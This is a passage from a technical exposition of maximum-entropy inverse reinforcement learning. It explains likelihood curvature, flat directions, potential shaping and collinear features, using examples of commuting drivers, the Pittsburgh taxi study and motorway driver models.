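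$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,t} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i) = \ell(\theta) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,t}\Bigl(V(s_{t+1}^i) - E\bigl[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t^i,a_t^i\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The extra term measures how lucky the demonstrations were, judged by the reward at weights θ. Its average over all possible demonstrations is zero, so the two objectives agree with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the frequencies of outcomes don't exactly match their transition probabilities, so the equivalence holds only approximately, as Gleave and Toyer note.

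The luck term can also make the negative log-likelihood non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a two-step example with two states, x and y. The agent starts in x. Action a always takes it to y, while action b takes it to x or y with equal probability. Only the action at the second step earns a reward, which is θ_x for a in state x, θ_y for a in state y, and 0 for b in either state. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the agent chooses b, lands in y and then chooses a.

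| θ_x | θ_y | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2919 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.6431 | 0.28 | 1.37 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.4802 | 0.43 | 1.05 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, and the negative log-likelihood is higher there than at both ends, so it isn't convex. The min-max loss values are consistent with convexity. The luck term causes this difference. It is largest in the middle row, where y is worth much more than x and landing in y after choosing b was therefore luckier. In other words, if y is so valuable, it is hard to explain why the agent didn't choose a, which leads to y for certain.

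So gradient ascent on the action likelihood has no guarantee of finding the best weights. In return, the action likelihood can be far more precise. Near the minimum of a loss, the error in the estimated weight is roughly the sampling noise in the gradient divided by the curvature. Suppose the driver is in fact indifferent to waiting and makes n trips over the two crossings. Both objectives have a curvature of 0.0025 at θ = 0, but the noise differs:

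- Feature matching compares the model with the share of trips on which she actually waited, which has a variance of 0.25/n. The variance of the estimate is 0.25/(0.0025² n), or 40,000/n.
- The action likelihood uses only which crossing she chose, and its gradient has a variance of 0.0025/n. The variance of the estimate is 1/(0.0025 n), or 400/n.

With 10,000 trips, the standard errors are 2 and 0.2. Feature matching needs 100 times as many trips for the same precision because it counts every closed gate as evidence about her preferences. For the same reason, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's error bounds for the min-max loss contain the dynamics variance.

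Ziebart and colleagues had already noted in a footnote to their 2008 paper that, in random environments, removing the variance that the environment adds to the demonstrated counts makes better use of limited data. They sketch a procedure that first fits the model to the raw counts, then runs the resulting policy in the environment to improve the estimates of those counts. They warn that the log-likelihood involved is non-convex.

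For the two crossings, we can remove this variance by crediting the driver with 0.55 of a wait for each trip north and 0.45 for each trip south, whether or not she waited. The average then depends only on her choices, and matching it gives the same estimate as the action likelihood. Convexity is not a problem here either, because she makes only one choice per trip and no chance event comes before it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether, with several choices and chance events in between, any algorithm can be both computationally tractable and as precise as the data allow, even when the states and actions fit in a small table.

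The three objectives compare as follows for the two crossings, again for a driver who is indifferent to waiting.

| Objective | Curvature at θ = 0 | Convex loss in general? | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximate path distribution | 0.25 | Yes | 4/n |
| Min-max loss | 0.0025 | Yes | 40,000/n |
| Likelihood of actions | 0.0025 | No | 400/n |

The precision that makes the first row look best is misleading. The row's estimate is right for an indifferent driver only because she has no preference to distort. For the driver who avoids the northern crossing nine times out of ten, 10,000 trips would give an estimate of −0.16 with a standard error of about 0.02, but the weight that produces her behaviour is −22.

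### Weights on things the driver can't influence

Suppose we add a rain feature, which is 1 on rainy mornings and 0 on dry ones, and that it rains on 30 per cent of mornings wherever she drives. The feature has the same expected value under every action, so its advantage and action variance are both zero, and all of its variance is dynamics variance. The curvature in the direction of the rain weight is therefore exactly zero.

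The min-max loss nevertheless has a slope in this direction. Suppose it happened to rain on four of the nine recorded mornings. Whatever the rain weight is, the model expects rain on 30 per cent of mornings, while the demonstrated average is 44 per cent. As a function of the rain weight, the loss is a constant plus

$$(0.30 - 0.44)\,\theta_{\text{rain}}.$$

This is a straight line with no minimum, so gradient descent raises the rain weight by the same amount at every step and never stops, as if the driver's liking for rain had no limit. If it had rained on two of the nine mornings, the weight would have kept falling instead. An exact match would take 2.7 rainy mornings, which is impossible. The predicted behaviour stays the same as the weight changes, so checking the model's predictions on this commute would not reveal the problem.

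The action likelihood, by contrast, is flat in the rain weight, because the weight adds the same amount to the value of every action and cancels out of the action probabilities. Gradient ascent therefore leaves the weight at its starting value, which is still arbitrary, instead of making it grow.

The fitted weight can also diverge when the driver has a little influence over whether she waits. Depending on how she chooses between the two crossings, her chance of waiting is between 45 and 55 per cent. If she is indifferent and makes 100 trips, there is a 37 per cent chance that the recorded share of trips with a wait is at or beyond one of these limits, in which case no finite weight minimises the min-max loss. A finite weight maximises the action likelihood unless she uses the same crossing on all 100 trips.

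In these cases, no policy can achieve the demonstrated feature counts, which violates a condition that Ziebart and colleagues state in their 2010 paper. The condition holds if the demonstrated averages use the known transition probabilities instead of the observed outcomes. For rain, this replaces 44 per cent with 30 per cent, which removes the slope.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour keep the weights within a fixed distance of zero in their analysis. This stops the rain weight from growing forever, but the weather in the sample still determines its sign. They also describe a cleaner solution, which is to project the weights onto the directions with positive curvature before computing the loss. The rain weight then has no effect on the loss, so the slope of the loss in that direction is zero.

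Ziebart and colleagues also suggest letting the model's counts differ from the demonstrated counts by a small amount ε. This adds a penalty of ε|θ_rain| to the loss, and the best rain weight is zero once ε exceeds the gap of 0.144 between the two averages. Over nine mornings, the standard error of the average is 0.153, so a tolerance of one standard error is enough to make the best weight zero in this case.

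## Weight combinations that demonstrations can never determine

Even in a deterministic environment, demonstrations can't determine some combinations of weights, just as they can't determine the rain weight. In such an environment, a direction v in weight space is exactly flat if v·f is the same on every possible trajectory from a given start. Moving the weights along v adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward, so the probabilities don't change. In a random environment, v is exactly flat if the agent's choices never affect the expected value of v·f.

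If the demonstrations include trips between different places, v·f only has to be constant among the possible routes for each trip.

### Why a flat direction is flat everywhere

If the likelihood L has zero curvature along a direction v at one point, then L is constant along v. This is not true of functions in general. For example, −x⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its peak but falls away on both sides. The kernel of the curvature C is the set of directions v for which Cv = 0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the kernel is the same at every θ, and that moving the weights along v leaves behaviour unchanged if and only if v is in the kernel.

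In a deterministic environment, the curvature along v is the variance of v·f, so if it is zero, v·f is the same on every trajectory that has positive probability. Every possible trajectory has positive probability because an exponential is never zero, so v·f is the same on all of them. This depends only on the roads and the features, not on the weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument for large populations of interacting agents.

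In a random environment, zero curvature along v means that the advantage of every action, measured in v·f, is zero. The kernel is the same at all weights, even though advantages generally depend on the policy and so on the weights. Working backwards from the last step shows this. At the last step, every action available in a given state adds the same amount of v·f, so the agent's choice there doesn't affect the total. One step earlier, the future amount therefore depends only on which state comes next, so the advantages at that step don't depend on the later policy. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that the advantages are zero under every policy.

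So one can find the exactly flat directions at zero weights, before recording any trips. If two different weight vectors both maximise L, then L is constant on the line segment between them because it is concave, so their difference is in the kernel.

### Potential shaping

Suppose we subtract two units of reward whenever the driver enters a certain junction and add them back when she leaves it. A route that passes through the junction has the same total reward as before. If the junction is her destination, the total for every route falls by two units. Either way, she has no reason to change her route.

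We can do the same at every junction s, with a different charge ψ(s) at each. A step from s to s′ then gains

$$\psi(s) - \psi(s'),$$

and along a whole route the intermediate charges cancel, which leaves ψ(start) − ψ(end). This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, and ψ is the potential. When trips have a fixed number of steps, the potential can also depend on the time. In a random environment, the average of ψ over the possible next states replaces ψ(s′).

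Potential shaping is the only kind of reward change that never alters behaviour, apart from changes in situations that never occur. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for very general state and action spaces, extending earlier results for finite ones. The reason is simple for routes. If a reward change adds the same total to every route, all ways of finishing the trip from a given junction must add the same amount. Otherwise, two routes with the same beginning would have different totals added. If ψ(s) is the amount added from junction s to the end of the trip, a step from s to s′ must add ψ(s) − ψ(s′).

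If the reward can be any function of state, action and time, there is a great deal of freedom. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result: for any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function ν that is zero at the end, there is exactly one reward that produces π and has ν as its value function. Without discounting, it is

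$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - E\bigl[\nu_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\bigr].$$

The policy therefore gives no information about ν. Shehab and colleagues choose among the possible rewards by preferring those that either change least often over time or need the fewest features.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the ambiguity to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and lists two remedies: restrict the form of the reward, or adopt a normalisation, which is a convention that fixes the potential. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features restricts its form, often strongly. On the commute, the smallest eigenvalue of C is 0.89, so no nonzero combination of kilometres and minutes is a potential shaping, and the kernel contains only zero. Flat directions appear when the features can express a potential.

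### Features that always add up

In the simplest case, each state has one feature, which counts the visits to that state, and every trajectory has the same number of steps. Suppose a robot spends ten steps moving among three rooms. Its three counts always add up to ten, so adding 5 to every weight adds 50 to the reward of every trajectory. Weights of 0, 1 and 3 therefore produce the same behaviour as weights of 5, 6 and 8. The demonstrations can show how much better one room is than another, but not whether the reward for being in any room is positive or negative.

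The rules of movement can add flat directions. On a chessboard, a robot that must move to an adjacent square at every step alternates between black and white. In ten steps it visits five squares of each colour, so we can raise the weights of all the black squares by the same amount without changing the probability of any path. If the robot may stand still, this extra flat direction disappears.

Duplicate features are another common cause. Suppose the table of the driver's routes lists distance in miles as well as kilometres. A mile is 1.609 kilometres, so raising the weight per kilometre by 1 and lowering the weight per mile by 1.609 leaves every route's reward the same. The best weight per kilometre was −0.035 before miles were added. With both columns in the model, weights of −0.035 per kilometre and 0 per mile fit the demonstrations as well as weights of +1 per kilometre and −1.665 per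 mile.

### The 22 counts in the taxi study

The Pittsburgh taxi study has the same problem in a form that is harder to spot. Ziebart and colleagues described each route with 22 counts. They sorted the miles of road in three ways, by road type, by speed and by number of lanes, and also counted the transitions between segments as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same drivers, give an example of such counts:

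| Sorted by | Miles in each category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | 3.3, 2.0, 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Speed | 4.0, 1.1, 0.5, 0 | 5.6 |
| Lanes | 0.5, 3.3, 1.8 | 5.6 |

The features in each group add up to the length of the route because every segment has one road type, one speed category and one lane category. So raising all the road-type weights by some amount and lowering all the speed weights by the same amount leaves every route's reward unchanged, as does the same trade between speed and lanes. A trade between road type and lanes combines these two, so it doesn't add a third. The likelihood is therefore exactly flat in at least two directions, and the trips can determine at most 20 independent combinations of the 22 weights. This is a deduction from the description of the features, not a result from either paper.

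The turn counts alone don't add another flat direction, because their total varies between routes of the same length. It is 34 in the example, but another route of 5.6 miles might have ten transitions or fifty. However, Ziebart and colleagues also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, or edge, to penalise routes made up of many short roads. A route with n segments has n − 1 transitions, so lowering the cost per edge by 1.4 seconds and raising the cost of all five kinds of transition by 1.4 seconds lowers the total cost of every route by exactly 1.4 seconds. This gives a third flat direction, provided that the five kinds cover every transition; the companion paper has a separate category for U-turns. The drivers' choices are then equally compatible with a cost per edge of 1.4 seconds, zero or ten, if the turn costs change to match.

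This can happen even when no two of the 22 counts are closely correlated, so a table of pairwise correlations may not show it at all. The eigenvalues of C do show it, because C has one zero eigenvalue for each independent flat direction.

The flat directions also affect how to read the learned costs. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* plots one cost curve for road type and another for speed. Suppose a mile of interstate costs 20 for its type and a mile of local road costs 40, and speed adds 20 for fast roads and 40 for slow ones. Subtracting 15 from both type costs and adding it to both speed costs makes the type costs 5 and 25. Local roads now look five times as bad as interstates instead of twice as bad, but no route's total cost has changed. Differences within each curve stay the same, but ratios within a curve and the relative heights of the two curves depend on an arbitrary split between type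 and speed.

The companion paper's larger model has many more flat directions. Ziebart and colleagues add a separate feature for every road segment to capture whatever the general features miss. Highway miles are then a weighted sum of visits to highway segments, so the segment weights can reproduce the effect of the road-type weights. They can also express the junction charges described above by lowering the reward of every road into a junction and raising the reward of every road out of it by the same amount. The model also has copies of features that are active only at certain times of day. If the copies cover the whole day and the original feature is kept, the original equals their sum. The paper adds a penalty on squared weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty also selects among these equivalent solutions.

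### Where the optimiser stops

Without such a penalty, the choice depends on the algorithm and its starting point. Plain gradient ascent follows the gradient f̃ − E[f]. In a deterministic environment, if v is an exactly flat direction, v·f has the same value on every route, so the gradient has no component along v, even if we estimate E[f] from a handful of sampled trajectories. The component of the weights along v therefore keeps its starting value, and the algorithm converges to the solution closest to where it began. In a random environment, the min-max loss can have a slope along v, as it did for rain.

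*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves the corresponding result for linear models whose loss reaches its minimum at a finite prediction. It also shows that random mini-batches don't change the end point, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. The argument applies here too, because every gradient lies in one fixed subspace.

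Newton's method needs the inverse of C, which doesn't exist if C has a nonzero kernel. AdaGrad scales the step for each weight using that weight's past gradients, so the step is generally no longer at right angles to v and the weights drift along it.

Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight instead of adding to it:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i \exp\bigl(\eta\, g_i\bigr),$$

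where θ_i is here a positive cost, g_i is the slope of the likelihood in that cost, and η is the step size. The logarithm of each cost moves by ηg_i, so now the component of the logarithms along v stays constant, and the costs themselves can move along v. No cost can change sign, and a cost that starts at zero stays there.

The commute with both kilometres and miles shows how much this matters. All four solutions below predict exactly the same trips.

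| Method | Starting weights | Final weight per km | Final weight per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | −0.025 | −0.016 |
| Gradient ascent | −1 | +0.145 | −0.289 |
| Exponentiated gradient | −1 | −0.007 | −0.045 |
| Exponentiated gradient | −0.000001 | −0.034 | −0.001 |

In the second row, the driver appears to like kilometres and dislike miles. When gradient ascent starts at zero, the split between the two weights depends on the choice of units. Kilometres get 72 per cent of the total effect only because a distance is a larger number in kilometres than in miles.

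In the last row, nearly all the weight is on one feature. *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems* (2025) describes how multiplicative updates that start close to zero approximately minimise the sum of the weights' sizes, which favours solutions with few large weights. Ziebart and colleagues mention a similar effect as an advantage of the algorithm. The third row shows that the effect depends on the starting point.

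In the taxi study *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, exponentiated gradient preserves the product of all the road-type costs divided by the product of all the speed costs. The algorithm starts from random weights, so unless the penalty changes this ratio, those weights determine its final value.

Running the optimiser from two different starts is an easy test for flat directions. If both runs converge but to different weights, the difference between the weights is an exactly flat direction. The usual way to get a unique answer is to adopt a convention. Alkır and colleagues, for example, require certain parameters to add up to zero and start gradient descent from a point that satisfies this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one reward from each set of equivalent ones. Repeated runs then agree, but the demonstrations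 still contain no information about the part that the convention fixed.

### When unchanged behaviour is enough

All the solutions predict the same behaviour for the same driver on the same roads, so the differences between them don't matter for that purpose. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish imitation in the same environment, where the distribution over trajectories is what matters, from using the reward elsewhere, where the reward itself may be of interest.

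The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose the robot with three rooms may now leave at any time and earn nothing afterwards. It does best to stay for all ten steps if the weights are 5, 6 and 8, but to leave immediately if they are −5, −4 and −2. Demonstrations over a fixed ten steps could not distinguish the two sets, so a designer who picked one by convention would have had no warning of this difference.

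Some flat directions are harmless well beyond the roads where the demonstrations took place. Offsetting changes to the weights on distance in kilometres and distance in miles leave the reward the same on any road. Offsetting changes to the weights on road type, speed and lanes do the same in any city where each segment has one category of each kind. A direction causes trouble only if it is flat where the demonstrations took place but not where somebody uses the reward.

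The same fact means that more data can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two sufficiently different transition rules, or two discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition under which this fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, demonstrations from both environments fit the new reward and the original equally well. For reward weights, a direction remains undetermined only if it is exactly flat in both environments. Demonstrations in which the robot could leave early would therefore determine its reward for the rooms, but demonstrations from a second city would not determine separate weights for kilometres and miles, because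 the two distances are proportional in every city.

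## What makes the likelihood nearly flat

Demonstrations can determine a combination of weights in principle but constrain it only weakly in practice. In the commute example, L isn't exactly flat along any combination of kilometres and minutes, but it curves about 100 times less along (1, −1) than along (1, 1). A small eigenvalue of C can have four causes: features that are almost perfectly correlated, a feature that hardly varies, a driver who almost always makes the same choice, or a method that compares the driver's route with only a few alternatives. The eigenvalue alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

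### Features that nearly move together

Take two features whose counts have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ under the learned policy. Then

$$C = \sigma^2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives σ²(1 + ρ) times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives σ²(1 − ρ) times (1, −1). These are the two eigenvalues, so for a positive correlation the condition number is

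$$\kappa = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For a variance of 1:

| Correlation ρ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 1,999 |

Even a small increase in the correlation, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the flat direction ten times flatter. The correlation in both driving examples is 0.98, which gives their κ of 100. If the correlation is negative, the two directions swap and (1, 1) is the flat one.

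Three or more features can be nearly collinear even if no pair of them is highly correlated. Suppose the driver chooses among routes of almost the same length, and every kilometre is motorway, main road or local road, so more of one type means less of the others. If the kilometre count for each type has a variance of 1 and each pair of counts has a correlation of −0.49, the eigenvalue along (1, 1, 1) is 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02. The other two eigenvalues are 1.49, so κ is about 75. Two features with a correlation of this size would have a κ of only 2.9.

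Any two of these counts together explain 94 per cent of the variance of the third, although either one alone explains only 24 per cent. A regression of each count on the others would therefore reveal a near-dependence that is easy to miss in a table of pairwise correlations. If each pairwise correlation were −0.5, the total would be constant and the likelihood exactly flat in this direction, as it was for the robot in three rooms.

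The risk grows when software generates the features. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with the state variables and all their squares and pairwise products. It then ranks each candidate by how well it alone predicts the estimated log-probability of a trajectory. A variable spread evenly between 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.996 with its square, so if one predicts well, the other does too, and the ranking can select both.

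On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a policy learned from the selected features scored 455, compared with 115 using all the candidate features and 500 for the expert. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations explain the score of 115. Near-collinearity may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, and on the other two tasks the full set did about as well as the selected features.

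### Features that hardly vary

The smallest eigenvalue of C can't exceed the smallest variance of any single count, so one feature whose count hardly varies is enough to make L nearly flat in some direction.

Sometimes the likelihood is nearly flat only because of the choice of units. If we measure the trip to the station in kilometres and seconds instead of kilometres and minutes, κ rises from 100 to about 92,000. Dividing each count by its standard deviation brings κ back to 100. The remaining 100 comes from the correlation between the features, which rescaling them individually can't change.

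We can tell whether a feature really lacks variation by comparing its variance with the plausible size s of its weight. The product s² Var(f) is the variance in reward that the feature would cause with a weight of that size, and it is the same in any units. If a weight of 0.05 per kilometre is plausible for the commute, the variance of 50.5 at zero weights gives a product of 0.13. In metres, the variance is a million times larger and the plausible weight a thousand times smaller, so the product is unchanged.

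Suppose that under the learned policy one trip in a thousand includes a ferry, and that a weight of 1 is plausible for it. The variance times the squared weight is then only 0.001. Changing the ferry weight by 1 lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.0005, so even with a thousand trips we can hardly distinguish a driver who enjoys ferries from one who doesn't care. Dividing the ferry count by its standard deviation would raise its variance, and therefore the curvature, to 1. But it would also shrink the plausible weight from 1 to 0.03, so the trips would contain no more information about ferries than before.

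Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the preferences of individual motorway drivers from eight features, such as speed, acceleration and closeness to the car in front. They divide each feature count by its largest value in the data. This cancels the units but doesn't guarantee much variation, since a count that runs from 950 to 1,000 ends up between 0.95 and 1.

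A feature can also be rare in the data because the driver avoids it. If few trips offer a ferry, the ferry count has a tiny variance whatever the weights are. If every trip offers one and she always takes the road instead, the variance is large at zero weights and shrinks only as the ferry weight becomes very negative. Computing C at zero weights therefore distinguishes the two cases.

### A driver who almost always makes the same choice

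On the trip to the station, u is the sum of the two weights and sets the probability of a long route. The eigenvalue in the steep direction is

$$8\,P(\text{long})\,P(\text{short}) = \frac{2}{\cosh^2 u}.$$

It is largest when she is indifferent and falls as her preference for short routes strengthens. The table keeps w, the difference between the weights, at zero.

| u | Share of long trips | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) | κ | Correlation |
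|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 12% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 42 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.25% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.01 |

At u = −3 she takes a long route about once in 400 trips. Kilometres and minutes are then nearly uncorrelated, because half of the little remaining variation is between the two short routes, and the longer of those is quicker. L is nearly flat in both directions here, even though the condition number κ is 1, which is usually a good sign. One should therefore read κ together with the size of the eigenvalues. For strong preferences the steep eigenvalue is close to 8e^(−2|u|), so each extra unit of reward difference between short and long routes divides it by e.

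If all her recorded trips are short, no finite value of u maximizes L, because the part of L that depends on u is log P(short), which keeps rising towards zero as u becomes more negative.

The general condition can be seen by plotting each route as a point, with kilometres on one axis and minutes on the other, and stretching a rubber band around the points. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) gives the classical result that, if there are no exactly flat directions, finite best weights exist exactly when the demonstrated average lies strictly inside the band. The four routes to the station form a thin rectangle. For a driver who takes only short routes, the average lies on one of its short sides. If she uses both main roads and back streets, w still has a finite best value and only u diverges.

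The ambiguity is greater if she always takes the same route, because her average is then at a corner. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) shows that the likelihood in this case increases along a whole cone of directions. If she always takes route A, the probability of her trips approaches 1 as the weights go to infinity along (−1, 0), (0, −1) or even (−1, 0.8). The last direction implies that she dislikes distance but likes spending more time on the road. Maximum entropy therefore doesn't solve the old problem of inferring a reward from perfectly optimal behaviour when the driver never deviates.

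Her trips still contain some information. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, treats the parameter as having gone to infinity in a certain direction and constructs one-sided confidence intervals. Suppose all nine of her trips to the station are short. A driver who takes long routes more than 28 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making nine short trips in a row. We can therefore be fairly confident that u is below −0.46, but we can't put an upper limit on how strongly she dislikes long routes.

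Software often reports a finite answer anyway because, as Eck and Geyer (2018) point out in *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families*, ordinary programs stop once the likelihood hardly changes. The predicted probabilities are nearly right by then, but the size of the weights depends on the stopping rule. Eck and Geyer find the diverging directions from the near-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher information where the program stopped. They assume that the features are not nearly collinear, since collinearity also produces small eigenvalues. Computing C at zero weights helps here too. A small eigenvalue is already there if the available routes make two features nearly collinear, but it appears only as the weights grow if the driver's consistency is the cause.

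The collision weight in the motorway study is of this kind. Some of the alternative trajectories that Huang and colleagues generate end in a collision. If no recorded trajectory does, making the weight more negative always improves the fit. They fix the weight at −10 instead of learning it, because this made the model more accurate. Suppose a scene has 30 alternatives that are equally good except that ten have a collision count of 1. At a weight of −10, those ten have a combined probability of about 0.00002, so changing the weight to −20 would improve the scene's log-likelihood by only about 0.00002. Both values fit the data almost equally well, so −10 is best read as a way to rule out collisions, not as an estimate of how much drivers want to avoid them.

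### Noisier drivers can reveal more

If too much consistency makes L flat, some inconsistency should help. At temperature β, the steep eigenvalue for the trip to the station is

$$\frac{2}{\beta^2 \cosh^2(u/\beta)}.$$

For a driver with u = −3, the eigenvalue is 0.02 at a temperature of 1 and 0.10 at a temperature of 2.5. At 2.5, she takes a long route about one time in twelve, and each trip provides about five times as much information about u as at 1, which is close to the maximum possible. At a temperature of 10, she takes long routes 35 per cent of the time, and the eigenvalue falls back to 0.02 because her choices depend too little on the reward.

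Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. In some decision problems with one state and two actions, a perfectly rational agent's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a noisy agent's policy reveals it completely. For example, if one action is always better by an unknown amount, a rational agent always takes it, but a noisy agent makes fewer mistakes when the amount is larger. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly. If mistakes are rare, learning those probabilities takes many demonstrations.

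Chan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true reward. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states and 64 possible rewards each, and modelled eight kinds of irrationality. With enough data, seven of the eight had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did.

A driving simulation with four possible rewards varied how far ahead the driver planned. With a horizon of seven steps, the car behaved much the same under all four rewards, and its behaviour provided only 0.004 nats of information about the reward out of a possible 1.39. With a horizon of three steps, it provided 0.70 nats, because the short-sighted driver sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when the reward for speed was high. Short-sightedness, like noise, helps because it makes behaviour vary more with the reward.

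The benefit depends on modelling the irrationality correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated short-sighted and otherwise biased agents as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating a person's rationality is particularly harmful. In the maximum-entropy model, behaviour depends only on the weights divided by the temperature. If we assume a temperature of 1 for the driver whose temperature is 2.5, we infer a u of −1.2 instead of −3. With demonstrations alone, this error shrinks every weight by the same factor and leaves the trade-offs between features intact. The error does more harm when a robot combines demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, such as answers to questions, because people may be noisier in one kind of feedback than in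 another.

A nearly deterministic policy makes the likelihood nearly flat in some directions, but not exactly flat. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a noisily rational policy with a known temperature determines the reward, apart from potential shaping and changes that move reward between possible next states without altering its average. In principle, then, a driver who takes a long route once in 400 trips reveals as much about her reward as one who takes it every other trip, but it takes hundreds of trips to see how rare the first driver's choice is.

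### Alternatives chosen by a sampler

A car on a motorway has infinitely many possible trajectories, so some methods replace them with a sample. Huang and colleagues do this, as do Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. For each recorded scene, they generate K candidate trajectories and compute the partition function over only these. C is then the covariance of feature counts over the candidates, averaged over the scenes.

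Within one scene, the probability-weighted deviations of the K candidates from their average add up to zero. At most K − 1 of them can be independent, so each scene adds curvature in at most K − 1 directions, or only one direction if there are two candidates. Sampling trajectories to estimate C, as described earlier, has the same limit, but it makes only the estimate of the curvature wrong, whereas here the likelihood that the method maximises is itself flat.

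Different scenes can contribute different directions, so M scenes together can reach a rank of M(K − 1). Huang and colleagues use 35 training scenes per driver, up to 33 candidates per scene and only eight features, so how they generate the candidates matters more than how many they generate. Every candidate follows a smooth polynomial curve for five seconds, and only the final speed and the final lane vary. Suppose the car starts at a steady speed and ends up Δ metres per second faster. Adding up the acceleration over the five seconds gives Δ, and adding up the absolute value of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, gives 0.6Δ, so the ratio between the two totals is the same for every final speed.

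In such scenes, acceleration and jerk are therefore collinear, apart from small errors in how the simulated car tracks the curve. A real driver can make the same change of speed gently or abruptly, but the candidate trajectories include only one way of making it. Huang and colleagues also replace each recorded trajectory with a polynomial, because the jerk of real driving didn't match that of their smooth candidates. This removes most of the recording's evidence about the driver's jerk. Any curvature that separates the two weights must come from scenes in which the car is already accelerating at the start, because these break the proportionality.

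Wu and colleagues generate only collision-free candidates. A collision feature would be zero for all of them, so the likelihood would be exactly flat in its weight, whereas in the study by Huang and colleagues the same weight tends to minus infinity. Wu and colleagues also resample their candidates so that each region of feature space contains about the same number. When all weights are zero, the candidates are equally probable, so C is the covariance of their features. Resampling therefore adds curvature for features that the original sampler seldom varied.

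Whether such flatness is an artefact depends on what the candidates represent. Huang and colleagues assume that a driver imagines a limited set of plans and chooses among them. If so, and the sampler produces the plans she had in mind, the flatness is genuine, because she never considered changing speed with more or less jerk. But if the candidates are a stand-in for all possible trajectories, a more varied sample would restore the missing curvature. Recomputing the eigenvalues with a larger or differently generated candidate set shows how much they depend on the sampler, but not which interpretation is right.

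A sampler can also cause weights to diverge. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, found that their objective often became unbounded with small batches of samples unless they added the demonstrations to the samples. In the commute example, suppose the driver takes route A and the sample contains only B, C and D. If both weights are −c, route A has a reward of −20c and the best sampled route has a reward of −40c. The estimated log-likelihood is then about 20c − log 2, which grows without limit as c increases. Including A in the sum keeps the log-likelihood at or below zero, although the best weights are still infinite if the driver never takes any other route.

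### How fast the curvature changes

An exactly flat direction is flat at all weights, but a small positive eigenvalue can change with the weights, even when the roads and features stay the same. In the table for the trip to the station, the steep eigenvalue falls by a factor of 100 between u = 0 and u = −3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on such changes, applied earlier to a small step, relies on pseudo-self-concordance. This property means that the curvature in any direction changes at a rate of at most a fixed multiple of that curvature.

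Ostrovskii (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, traces this property to work by Francis Bach in 2010 and notes that logistic regression has it too. Ordinary self-concordance, an older idea from optimisation, limits the third derivative by the second derivative to the power 3/2. The "pseudo" version drops the power, so the bound applies to relative changes. For two weight vectors θ and θ′ and any direction v, it gives

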